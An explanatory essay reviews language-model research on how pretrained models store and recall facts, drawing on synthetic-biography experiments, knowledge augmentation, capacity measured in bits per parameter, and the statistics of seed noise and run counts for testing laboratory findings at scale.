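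The most expensive test is a developer's own ablation, which means changing one part of the training recipe and retraining. Allen-Zhu cites a comparison by Nvidia, which trained 8B models on a trillion tokens from each of three datasets. Training on Nvidia's own Nemotron-CC gave an average score of 60.1 on ten benchmarks, compared with 57.0 for DCLM and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu. Nemotron-CC includes web text reworded by a language model, so the result fits the laboratory finding about knowledge augmentation. But the datasets also differ in how their makers selected pages, and an average over ten benchmarks does not measure recall of facts separately. The comparison is therefore good evidence for the dataset as a whole, but only weak evidence that rewording caused the improvement. Outsiders also see only the ablations that developers choose to publish.

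### How many runs a test needs

To measure seed noise, Allen-Zhu trained a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight random seeds. Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They varied by 9 points on FDA and 8 on SWDE, which test extracting facts from documents. The variation was still large when every run used the same data order and only the initial weights differed.

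If these figures are gaps between the best and worst of eight runs, the standard deviations are roughly a third as large, because eight draws from a normal distribution span about 2.85 standard deviations on average. The standard deviations would then be about 1.4 points for LAMBADA, 1 for BoolQ and 3 for FDA.

From the standard deviation one can work out how many runs a comparison needs. Let *σ* be the standard deviation between seeds and *δ* the true difference between two recipes. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance (the power of the test) of detecting a real one. Each recipe, or arm of the experiment, then needs about

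*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*² ≈ 15.7 × *σ*² / *δ*²

runs. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a difference of 1 point when the standard deviation is 1.5, the formula gives 15.7 × 2.25 ≈ 35.3, so 36 runs per arm. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it gives 4.

| Standard deviation between seeds | To detect 0.5 points | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points |
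|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 16 runs per arm | 4 | 1 |
| 1.5 points | 142 | 36 | 9 |
| 3 points | 566 | 142 | 36 |

The formula treats the standard deviation as known. When researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs, they need slightly more runs, about six per arm instead of four, and always at least two per arm.

Two arms of 36 runs at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens would take about 50,000 GPU-hours. At 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the same number of runs would cost about $7 million. Unsurprisingly, few teams repeat seeds at this scale. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives two recent comparisons at 1 to 8 billion parameters that used a single run per method.

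Researchers can reduce the number of runs they need by choosing less noisy benchmarks. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained twenty 1B models, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks that varied most between these runs were largely the same ones that varied most between the last checkpoints of a single run. A team with only one run can therefore still identify noisy benchmarks, and averaging over several checkpoints reduces the noise. The paper also ranks 25 training datasets using small models and then 1B models. The two rankings agreed more often on benchmarks where the differences between datasets were large relative to the noise, with a correlation of 0.79. But checkpoints from one run share the same starting values, so they can't show whether a particular gain would survive a new seed.

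Pairing also helps if the two runs in a pair share some of their random variation. Researchers give both runs the same seed and data order, then analyse the difference within each pair. If paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, half as many runs are enough. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* uses three such pairs at 3 billion parameters. All three showed large gains on LAMBADA and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. The difference on BLiMP, a grammar test, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so its direction remained unclear.

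The choice of test questions is a further source of error. A model that knows the answer to half of all possible questions will usually score between 47% and 53% on a test of 1,000. Papers often report only this sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeats one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and finds that the variation between runs is about twice the sampling error. Sampling error can also be serious when a test is very small. Verma's practical book on reinforcement learning, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes a ranking that changed when the test grew from 36 examples to 500.

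A failure to find a difference needs the same scrutiny. With three runs per arm and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.4 points either side of the measured difference. That is too imprecise to conclude that a predicted gain of 2 points is absent. It is better to report the largest gain that the interval still allows, as *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* does for an added constraint on a network's weights. In its comparison with the larger training budget, the interval excludes any reduction in loss greater than 0.0003, so a useful effect is unlikely. By contrast, Canon layers gave transformers no clear benefit at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but the model with them did better in all eight matched pairs of longer runs.

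### Matching the conditions

A test at scale can fail because the finding is wrong or because the larger run differed from the laboratory experiment in some other way. *Hubble* shows how much the number of exposures and their share of the data can matter. In the laboratory task Capo, a model trains on each biography 100 times and on nothing but biographies. One hundred exposures among 500 billion tokens of web text make up a much smaller share of the training data. A fair test has to match the number of exposures and report their share of the data. Researchers can separate these two factors by first diluting the facts in a small model's training data, before training a large one.

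The number of training tokens per parameter varies just as widely. The 8B *Hubble* model trained on the smaller corpus had 12.5 tokens per parameter, and the 1B model trained on the larger corpus had 500. An 8B Llama 3 model had nearly 1,900. A result about how much a network can store, or how soon it learns a skill, may differ across these ratios.

Lampinen and colleagues found that the same model failed on isolated reversals but got some right when other facts supported the answer. A laboratory dataset that states each fact in only one sentence may therefore exaggerate a weakness that the redundancy of real text partly hides.

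Learning rates need tuning as carefully at scale as in the laboratory. If a team tunes the new method carefully but takes the baseline's settings from an older paper, the new method will look better than it is. Allen-Zhu cites new optimisers (procedures that update a network's weights) whose developers reported savings of 29–50% in training. When Wen and colleagues tuned the baseline properly, the savings at 1.2 billion parameters were at most 9%.

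The test also has to use the same training stage as the laboratory experiment. In *Hubble*, the same inserts left either no trace in the model or a strong one, depending on when they appeared in training. A laboratory claim about pretraining therefore needs a test in pretraining, and fine-tuning a production model can give only indirect evidence for it.

### Writing the prediction down first

A large run produces dozens of scores, and some will be better with the new method by chance. If a researcher checks 13 independent benchmarks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. Real benchmarks overlap, so the exact figure will differ. Still, anyone who picks the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that supports the laboratory finding.

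Writing the prediction down beforehand removes this freedom. For a run like those in *Hubble*, a team might compare two models on biographies seen 64 times, one trained on reworded versions and the other on identical copies. It might predict that the first model will name a person's university from the name alone at least 10 percentage points more often than the second. The team should also say what would count against the prediction. If the whole 95% interval for the difference lies below 10 points, the claim about size fails. If the whole interval lies below 2 points, an amount the team has decided in advance to treat as negligible, the verdict is "not found". The team should test the explanation with a separate prediction, such as what a probe or activation patching should reveal inside the two models.

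The record should also include tests that the team ran but did not report. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* has a table comparing laboratory findings with their outcomes in larger runs, and most entries are based on published numbers. The table lists one finding, that a simpler output gate improves two designs, as observed both in the laboratory and at 1 to 3 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu reports neither set of experiments, so readers can't check how large the effect was or how many settings it appeared in.

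## Why a memorised fact may not be recalled

A language model can repeat a sentence from its training data word for word and still be unable to answer a simple question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), using biographies of invented people. They concluded that developers should rewrite important training text in several ways, that fine-tuning often comes too late to fix the problem, and that the cause is where the network stores each fact. There is fairly good evidence from larger models for the first conclusion, but much less for the other two.

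### The biography experiment

Allen-Zhu and Li wrote a program that generates biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Each person has a unique full name and six attributes: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major subject, an employer and the city where that employer has its headquarters. The program draws the first five independently, so a person's employer can't be guessed from their university. It uses about 50 sentence patterns for each attribute. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and continues with five sentences that call her "she". In the simplest dataset, each person has a single biography, and the attributes always come in the same order.

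The researchers trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters on these biographies alone, for about 540 passes through the whole set. By the end, it predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. This tests knowledge extraction, which means answering a question about a fact seen in training rather than repeating the sentence that stated it. The model had trained on everyone's biography, so the fine-tuning only needed to teach it how to answer questions.

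The model gave exactly the right answer to 9.7% of the test questions. More than half of these correct answers were birth dates, which it got right 33% of the time. It could have guessed some of the rest, because 13.7% of the companies have their headquarters in New York. With full fine-tuning, the model correctly answered almost every question about the people in the fine-tuning set, so it had learned the format. But it had memorised those answers without learning how to find answers about other people.

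A larger model, with 682 million parameters (nearly 7,000 for each person), failed in the same way after 1,350 passes through the data. Fine-tuning might have damaged the stored facts, so Allen-Zhu and Li also tried LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. Accuracy rose only slightly. They also had a Llama model write the biographies in a freer, more natural style. With one such biography per person, accuracy was about 10%.

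### Varied biographies and practice questions

Accuracy rose sharply with knowledge augmentation, in which the training data state each fact in several ways.

| Training data | Accuracy on people outside the fine-tuning set |
|---|---|
| One biography each, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography each, random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
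| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |
| One biography each, fixed order, with questions about half the people mixed into pretraining | 86.6% |
| One biography each, random order, plus 100,000 other people with five varied biographies each | 86.8% |

The first five rows used the same number of training steps, so varying the biographies did not show the model each fact more often. Reordering the same six sentences helped more than rewording them in a fixed order. Putting each person's sentences in a single random order did not help, because that person's attributes still came in only one sequence. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore advise developers who rewrite training text to have the rewriting model reorder sentences as well. A small model is enough, since it doesn't need to know the facts. Even translating the biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40%.

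Mixing questions into pretraining was nearly as effective and needed no rewriting. The model trained from the start on everyone's biographies and on questions about half of the people. It first memorised the answers to those questions, then learned to connect them with the biographies, and only later could answer questions about the other half. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers. However, questions made up 80% of the training tokens, and accuracy was lower with a smaller share. For comparison, only 2% of the first Llama model's training data came from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site.

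The last row of the table shows that rewriting some people's entries helps the model recall facts about the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li call the additional people celebrities, because the web has many differently worded accounts of famous lives. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about everyone else rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. With the Llama-written biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

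This benefit depends on similar data. When text from Wikipedia and books replaced the celebrities' biographies, the model's English improved but it still could not recall the biographical facts. The benefit was also smaller when the celebrities' biographies had a different format from the others, such as a random instead of a fixed order. So a developer may not need to rewrite every document, but might need varied examples of each kind.

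### Where the model stores a fact

When biographies present facts in a fixed order, a model can predict a person's employer from the birth date and birth city, without using the name. There are 67,200 × 200, or about 13.4 million, possible combinations of date and city, so among 100,000 people, fewer than one in a hundred shares both with somebody else. The date and city therefore nearly always identify the person. Predicting the employer from them works in training, but a question supplies only the name.

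Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes to check whether their models did this. They trained the probes to predict all six attributes from the network's last layer at six points in each biography, one just before each attribute. With one fixed biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy reached almost 100%. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probes predicted all six attributes almost perfectly from the first point, before the model had read any of them. In a second test, the model read only a person's name, and the probes' accuracy closely matched the fine-tuned models' accuracy on questions.

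In another dataset, the birth date always came before the birth city, while the order of the other sentences varied more. The probes predicted the city much better once the model had read the date, so the model still relied partly on the date.

Models that use the text on both sides of a word have a similar problem. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a version of BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. It could recall birth dates and majors but did poorly on most other attributes, even when trained on varied biographies. They attribute this to words like "Bellevue" and "WA" predicting each other so well that training does little to connect either word with a person.

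All this suggests that variety works by making the name the only reliable clue. Another result supports this. Replacing "she" with the full name in every sentence adds no facts and hardly changes the wording, but it improved recall and raised the probe's accuracy for the employer at the first point from about 2% to about 53%.

The evidence that storage location causes the failure is still indirect. Varied biographies change where the model stores a fact, but they also train the model to produce that fact in different contexts, and either could improve recall. Activation patching at the name would be a stronger test, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not try it. Their simple probe may also have missed information that the network stores in a more complicated form. This is less likely, because accuracy did not rise significantly when they gave the probe more freedom by adding small trainable changes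 inside the network.

### How a model learns to use the name

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied models during training, whereas the probes describe them afterwards. They adapted the biography data so that the model never saw the same biography twice, and tested it on sentence patterns it had not seen for that person. Their main model had 8 layers and 44 million parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary.

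They measured the loss on the attributes alone and compared it with that of an ideal model that knows how common each answer is but nothing about individuals. If 200 birth cities are equally likely, for example, such a model gives each a probability of 1/200, and its loss is

−ln(1/200) ≈ 5.3.

Any lower loss means that the model has learned something about particular people.

The model learned in three phases. It first quickly learned which answers were common and reached the loss of the ideal model. Then it stopped improving for a long time. Finally, it began to learn facts about individuals. The length of the plateau in the middle phase was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. The same pattern appeared at different model sizes and learning rates, and in networks without attention.

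During the plateau, the network was building the connections it needs for recall. In the usual account, an early attention layer gathers the parts of a name at its last token, the MLP layers look up facts about that person, and a later attention layer fetches the fact the sentence requires. Until the later attention layer works, training can't easily connect an error about someone's employer with that person's name, because the correction is spread over many irrelevant words.

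Zucchet and colleagues tested this by saving copies of one model at different stages of training, then training new models from scratch while forcing them to use the attention patterns of a saved copy. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model learned without a plateau. With patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps, it learned more slowly than with those of an untrained network. At that early stage, the saved model mostly attended to words that indicate the kind of attribute, such as "works for", and paid little attention to the name.

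This intervention shows that attention to names speeds up the learning of facts. But these biographies were all varied, so the experiment does not show why a model trained on one fixed biography per person fails. Earlier studies of larger pretrained models also found facts about a person at the last token of the name, but the models could recall those facts. Testing the explanation requires comparing them with facts that a large model can repeat but not recall. Until someone does this, the verdict on storage location is "not yet testable". The *Hubble* models would be suitable, because some were trained on identical copies of each biography and others on reworded ones.

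Zucchet and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for the celebrity effect. They made some people appear more often than others, with the probability of the person at rank *i* proportional to 1/*i*^α. At α = 0 everyone is equally common, and at α = 1 the second person appears half as often as the first. Values between 0.6 and 0.8 shortened the plateau most. The model seems to build its recall mechanism on the common people and then use it for everyone else. With uneven data, however, the rare people take longer to learn. Training on a small group first and then on everybody avoided much of this delay and left the model with more knowledge.

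So celebrities may help partly because they are frequent, and not only because their biographies vary. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment they were both.

### Does rewriting help larger models?

Allen-Zhu describes Nemotron-CC, the web corpus that did best in Nvidia's comparison, as an application of knowledge augmentation. The winning score of 60.1 came from a high-quality subset of the corpus, which combines the best-rated web pages with questions and answers that a 12-billion-parameter model wrote about such pages (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024, *Nemotron-CC*). The full dataset scored 57.8, less than a point above DCLM.

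Better selection probably explains much of the lead. In a separate comparison, Su and colleagues trained an 8B model on pages that their combined quality filters chose from part of the crawl, apparently without rewritten text. It averaged 59.1 on the same ten benchmarks.

They also tested rewriting on its own, using four more 8B models. In one training mix, the high-quality pages appeared eight times. Replacing four of those repetitions with rewritten versions raised the average score from 55.8 to 56.7. In a mix that included low-quality pages, rewriting those pages raised the average from 52.5 to 54.0. But the score on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge in the set, rose by only 0.2 points in the first case and fell by 1.1 in the second. Each mix was run only once, so changes this small could be noise.

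It is also unclear how rewriting produced the gains. Rewriting low-quality pages removes errors and clutter, which should help even if every fact still appears in only one form. Many of the rewritten high-quality texts are questions with answers, so they resemble both the practice questions in Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed training and the benchmarks. Su and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned facts more efficiently or just become better at answering questions.

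Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested how much rewritten text to include in training data. At Meta, they trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote ordinary web pages, either in clear encyclopaedic prose or as questions and answers. Training only on this rewritten text was no faster than training on web text. With large amounts of training data, a mix of one-third rewritten and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster. The best share of rewritten text was about 30%, and using a larger model for the rewriting did not reliably help.

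These results are useful for choosing a mix, but they provide little evidence about recall, because Kang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted held-out text. In the biography experiments, models trained on fixed and on varied biographies both predicted their training text almost perfectly, yet the model trained on fixed biographies recalled 9.7% of the facts and the model trained on varied ones recalled 96.6%. Kang and colleagues also varied the proportion of rewritten text, whereas the biography result concerns how many different ways each fact is worded. A corpus could consist entirely of rewritten pages and still contain most of its facts only once.

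The closest match to the laboratory design is *Hubble*, where an 8B model, when given a person's name, recalled details about them more accurately after training on many reworded biographies than after training on the same number of identical copies. A second close match comes from the development of Kimi K2, a production model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. In *Kimi K2*, the Kimi Team (2025) trained an early copy of the model on Wikipedia text in three ways, each with ten exposures to every document, and then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

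The model answered 23.76% of the questions correctly after ten repetitions of the original text, 27.39% after ten repetitions of one rewritten version, and 28.94% after a single pass through ten different rewritten versions. This test is more relevant than the Nvidia and Meta results because it keeps the number of exposures equal and measures recall directly.

However, variety may not account for most of this gain. About 3.6 of the 5.2 points came from replacing the original with one rewritten version, which the model saw ten times. The rewriting may have made the facts clearer, or the early copy may have already trained on the original articles, so that even one new version added some variety. Going from one version to ten added only about 1.6 points, with one score reported for each method. In the final training data, the team rewrote each large collection of factual text at most twice.

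The verdict on rewriting is "partly confirmed". It improved recall in a research run and in a production model, but the gain in Kimi K2 was about 5 points, compared with 87 in the laboratory. A smaller gain is to be expected because the web already describes most of Wikipedia's content in many different ways, and the celebrity effect suggests that a model trained on such text will recall even some facts that appear in only one form. Rewriting should therefore matter most for rare facts in unusual kinds of document, such as a company's internal records. SimpleQA does not test such facts separately.

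### Can later training repair the problem?

Allen-Zhu and Li write that a model that has memorised facts word for word "may never be fine-tuned to extract knowledge". They tried many fine-tuning settings and report that Jiang and colleagues confirmed their results on Llama-7B, a pretrained model. But Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned only on questions and answers, and they did not report what happens if the model trains further on new versions of the biographies, which would be the obvious remedy.

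*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) showed that a pretrained model can still learn new facts from varied text. The researchers used 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens, and 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. Llama 3 8B answered 39.49% correctly without seeing the texts, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worse after further training on the texts themselves. Training on paraphrases scaled poorly, and the researchers stopped producing them at 38 million tokens.

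The paper's own method, EntiGraph, worked much better. GPT-4 lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then writes a new text about each pair or group of three, explaining how they are related in that document. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as the source texts contain. After training on them, Llama answered 56.22% of the questions correctly. The original model scored 60.35% when it could search the source texts while answering, so the training gave about 80% of the improvement that searching the texts gave.

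The failure of the plain texts fits the biography experiments. Yang and colleagues suggest that limited variety is one reason, and give models' difficulty with reversing a statement as an example. The weak result for paraphrases fits less well, since rewording alone raised accuracy from 9.7% to 41% in the biography experiments. One possible reason is that many questions about a story require connecting several facts, while a question about a birth city requires only one.

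Yang and colleagues' mathematical model is built on such connections. In the model, a document states some relations directly, and a reader could work out others by following a chain, for example from A to B and from B to C. Training on the document teaches only the stated relations. Each new synthetic text picks two items at random and, if a chain joins them, states the relations along it. After *t* texts, the share of all relations that the model knows is roughly

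*p* + *C* × (1 − Σₖ μ(*k*) (1 − *a*ₖ)ᵗ).

Here *p* is the share of relations that the source states directly, and *C* sets how much more the synthetic texts can eventually add. The relations fall into groups, where μ(*k*) is the proportion in group *k* and *a*ₖ is the chance that one new text supplies a relation from that group. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and levels off when no deducible relations remain. This curve fits the measured scores well, although a formula with so many adjustable parameters would fit many smooth curves. If the account is right, EntiGraph helps mainly by writing out inferences, which differs from storing each fact at a name.

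Adding facts late can also damage recall of older ones. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on new people, its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Recall fell further when there were more new people. Mixing in some of the original biographies helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a simple network with no attention behaved the same way, so the researchers think the new facts overwrite old ones in the MLP layers. Yang and colleagues mixed general web text into their training, a common precaution against this kind of forgetting.

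There is strong laboratory evidence that fine-tuning on questions alone fails to make memorised facts recallable. The broader claim that nothing after pretraining can repair the problem is "not yet testable". EntiGraph teaches models new texts, so it cannot show whether a model can learn to recall facts it has already memorised in an unusable form. Training on reworded versions of the same biographies would not settle this either, because the model might learn the facts again. A better test would be to take a *Hubble* model that had memorised identical copies of biographies, train it on reworded biographies of half the people, and ask it about the other half.

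## Measuring how many facts a model can hold

A network of a given size can store only a limited number of facts, even when the training text states each one in many different ways. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li used biographies of invented people to measure this limit. Well-trained transformers stored about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. The figure is higher for random text, and it can fall almost to zero when facts make up a small share of the training data.

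### Counting the bits in a biography

Identifying one of *D* equally likely values takes log₂ *D* bits. The program that generates the biographies chooses each attribute's value uniformly and independently, so the bits for separate attributes can be added.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major subject | 100 | 6.64 |
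| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Total | | 46.59 |

The employer's city adds no information because the employer determines it. The facts about a million people therefore total about 46.6 million bits, and at 2 bits per parameter a model needs about 23 million parameters to store them. Allen-Zhu and Li also count one bit for each person's pronoun, which the program picks at random, and the information in the names. The program can produce 160 million names, so specifying which million it used takes about log₂ 160, or 7.3, bits per person. Including the pronouns and names raises the total to about 27 million parameters.

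To find out how many of these bits a model has learned, the researchers look at the probability it gives to each right answer. If an attribute has *D* possible values and the model gives the correct one a probability of *q*, the model has learned

log₂ *D* − log₂(1/*q*) = log₂(*qD*) bits.

A model that is certain of the right answer has all log₂ *D* bits, and one that spreads its guesses evenly has none. A model that gives the right birth city a probability of one half has 6.64 of the 7.64 bits. The researchers add these amounts over all people and attributes, include a similar term for the names, and divide by the number of parameters. They ignore the loss on phrases such as "was born on", which carry no information about a particular person.

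The result is a lower bound on how much information the parameters contain. A network's parameters can take only a limited number of combinations of values, and there must be enough combinations to distinguish the many datasets that the program might have produced. This argument requires random data, because a designer could build one known dataset into a network with no trainable parameters. It also requires knowing how many values the data could have taken and how likely each was, which nobody knows for ordinary web text.

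### What the limit depends on

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models for each dataset stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. When the data required 1.8 bits per parameter or less, the models learned almost everything. Depth and width made little difference in networks with at least two layers. The limit also held when invented identification codes replaced the biographies, across wide ranges of length and vocabulary.

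The models could use most of this knowledge. They answered questions about people outside the fine-tuning set nearly as well as they completed the original sentences. Only models at the capacity limit did noticeably worse, by a factor of about 1.2. But models trained on one fixed biography per person fail such questions despite also storing nearly 2 bits per parameter, so storing that much doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions about it.

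With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Differences between network designs also became clearer. Networks without any MLP layers matched the others after 1,000 exposures, which suggests that attention layers can store facts too, but they fell behind by a factor of more than 1.5 after 100. For this reason the Capo task in Part 4.1, which compares designs by their bits per parameter, uses 100 exposures. (Some designs without ordinary attention store more than transformers on this task.)

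Llama and Mistral models use gated MLPs, which compute two transformations of each token's vector and multiply the results. After seeing each fact 100 times, GPT-2-style models stored up to 1.3 times as much as these models, which Allen-Zhu describes in Part 4.1 as a loss of about 30%. Replacing the gated MLPs with ordinary ones removed the gap in the larger models. The gap also disappeared after 1,000 exposures, so gated MLPs seem to learn facts more slowly but can hold as many.

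Mixture-of-experts models replace each MLP with several smaller networks, the experts, and send each token to one or a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts per layer, which used 8.8% of their parameters for any one token. Counting all the parameters, capacity was lower than in ordinary models by a factor of 1.3 after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 after 100. Part 4.1 reports a much larger gap, with a 32-expert transformer learning perhaps a tenth as much after 100 exposures. Both results suggest slower learning, but they differ too much to give a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

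Developers often round a model's parameters to fewer bits after training to save memory. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce the stored knowledge, so the networks held 2 bits of knowledge per parameter out of a theoretical maximum of 8. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, although the researchers used only one rounding method and suggest that training with rounding in mind might do better.

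Allen-Zhu and Li predict that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, at 2 bits per parameter. They believe this exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. They counted about 20 billion words in these sources but guessed the number of bits per word. The prediction also extends the law to a model 14 times larger than any they tested.

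### Low-value text and source labels

Most web pages contain little that a developer would want a model to remember. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li took one-eighth of the training tokens from the biographies they wanted the model to learn. They drew the rest from a pool of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom the model never encountered. They trained for longer to keep the number of exposures to the useful biographies the same. The table shows how much less these models stored from the useful biographies than models trained on those biographies alone for 100 exposures.

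| Exposures to useful facts | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times less | 2 times less |
| 300 | 3 times less | No loss |
| 600 | 1.5 times less | Not tested |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times less | Not tested |

The label was a single special token in front of every useful biography. The model had to learn from the data that facts following this token were worth storing. When the low-value text repeated facts about only 1,000 people, it did no harm even without a label. The damage apparently comes from many new facts that each appear too rarely for the model to learn.

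Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting a domain name, such as wikipedia.org, in front of every web document. In their experiment, though, one token perfectly separated useful text from useless text, while a real website usually contains both.

### Why random strings give a higher figure

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a set of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each string carries 704.

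The researchers measured memorisation through compression. Encoding a token takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the model gives it, so a model can encode a string it has memorised in very few bits. They subtracted the encoded length of the whole dataset from its full information content to get the amount memorised. As they enlarged the dataset, this amount rose and then levelled off, and they took its highest value as the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter when they trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision increased it by less than 10%.

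The figure of 3.6 bits is closer to a limit on raw storage, while 2 bits is closer to the amount of usable factual knowledge a model can hold under very good conditions. In a random string, every token counts towards the total, and the model has nothing else to learn. In the biographies, only names and attributes count, but the model also has to store sentence patterns and a way of finding each attribute from a name. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the slightly lower capacity with fixed biographies to the space that memorised sentence structures take up. The model also has to produce a random string only as a continuation of the string's beginning, whereas it has to produce a fact about a person after many different sentences. Neither paper measures how much each difference contributes to the gap.

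Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text, and counted as memorised only what a model stored beyond the patterns a stronger model could predict. Once the dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less of each passage and began to improve on new text. They used these models to derive a formula for how reliably an outsider can tell from the loss whether a passage was in the training data. For a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 on three sizes of dataset, where 0.5 means guessing. The measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. This supports the idea that capacity grows in proportion to model size, but it doesn't confirm the figure of 3.6, because the formula multiplies capacity by an adjustable constant that could compensate for an error in that figure.

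### When facts are a small share of the data

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated exposure does not always get a fact into a model with spare capacity, although the laboratory law might suggest it would. The study mixed synthetic biographies into educational web text and trained models from the Pythia family on the mixture. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens recalled almost nothing about 1.28 million people when biographies made up 30% of the data, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%.

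Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters still scored near zero after training on 512 billion tokens, in which each person appeared about 3,000 times. Similar jumps appeared in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and for a simple task of calculating slopes.

They explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack of limited size. The network does best by using each bit of capacity where it reduces the total loss most. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity *M* as

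*C* + *A* × *M*^(−α),

where *C*, *A* and α are constants. The benefit of one more bit for web text is then proportional to *M*^(−α−1), which shrinks as the model grows. The benefit of one more bit about a person depends only on how often that fact appears. A small model therefore gains more from improving its predictions of ordinary text, and stores the fact only if its frequency exceeds a threshold proportional to

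1 / *M*^(α+1).

To test this, Gu and colleagues made some people's biographies more frequent than others and looked for the rarest biographies each model could recall. They predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the loss on web text and measured 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

The theory may also explain why more exposures largely repaired the damage in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with low-value text. Learning facts that appear once or never has almost no benefit, so those facts don't compete for capacity in the long run. Web text contains patterns worth learning, so it keeps competing for capacity however long training lasts.

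A developer who tests a specialised dataset on a small model may therefore see no benefit and discard data that a larger model would have learned from. Including fewer facts can help the small model. When Gu and colleagues kept a random 56% of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated those more often, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from near zero to 39.8%. Keeping 62.5% left it near zero. Restating real Wikipedia biographies as very short lists of names, dates and occupations also helped, because each fact took fewer tokens and could appear more often. In the best case, a model learned 20 times as many facts.

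The researchers also checked production models by testing base models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families on questions about people and things with Wikipedia pages. They used page views to estimate how often a fact appears in training. The popularity a fact needed for a model to recall it reliably generally fell with model size, roughly as a power law, but at a different rate in each family. The frequency threshold is only "partly confirmed", because page views are a crude measure of frequency and a threshold that declines with size does not show that individual facts appear suddenly. Real datasets also mix facts with very different frequencies, which would smooth out any jump in the total number of facts recalled.

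### Source labels in real pretraining

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tests a method very close to the labels that Allen-Zhu and Li proposed. Tianyu Gao and colleagues put information such as a document's web address in front of its text during pretraining, then removed the addresses near the end so the model would also work without them. This sped up pretraining by as much as 33% across several model sizes and datasets. Adding a suitable address to the prompt after training improved results further and reduced harmful outputs.

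The verdict is "partly confirmed". Labels help in real pretraining, but the speed-up there was measured by general performance on test tasks, so it can't be compared with the tenfold gain in stored facts in the laboratory. The researchers can't explain how the labels help. They also did not repeat their runs, though they argue that results should vary little between runs.

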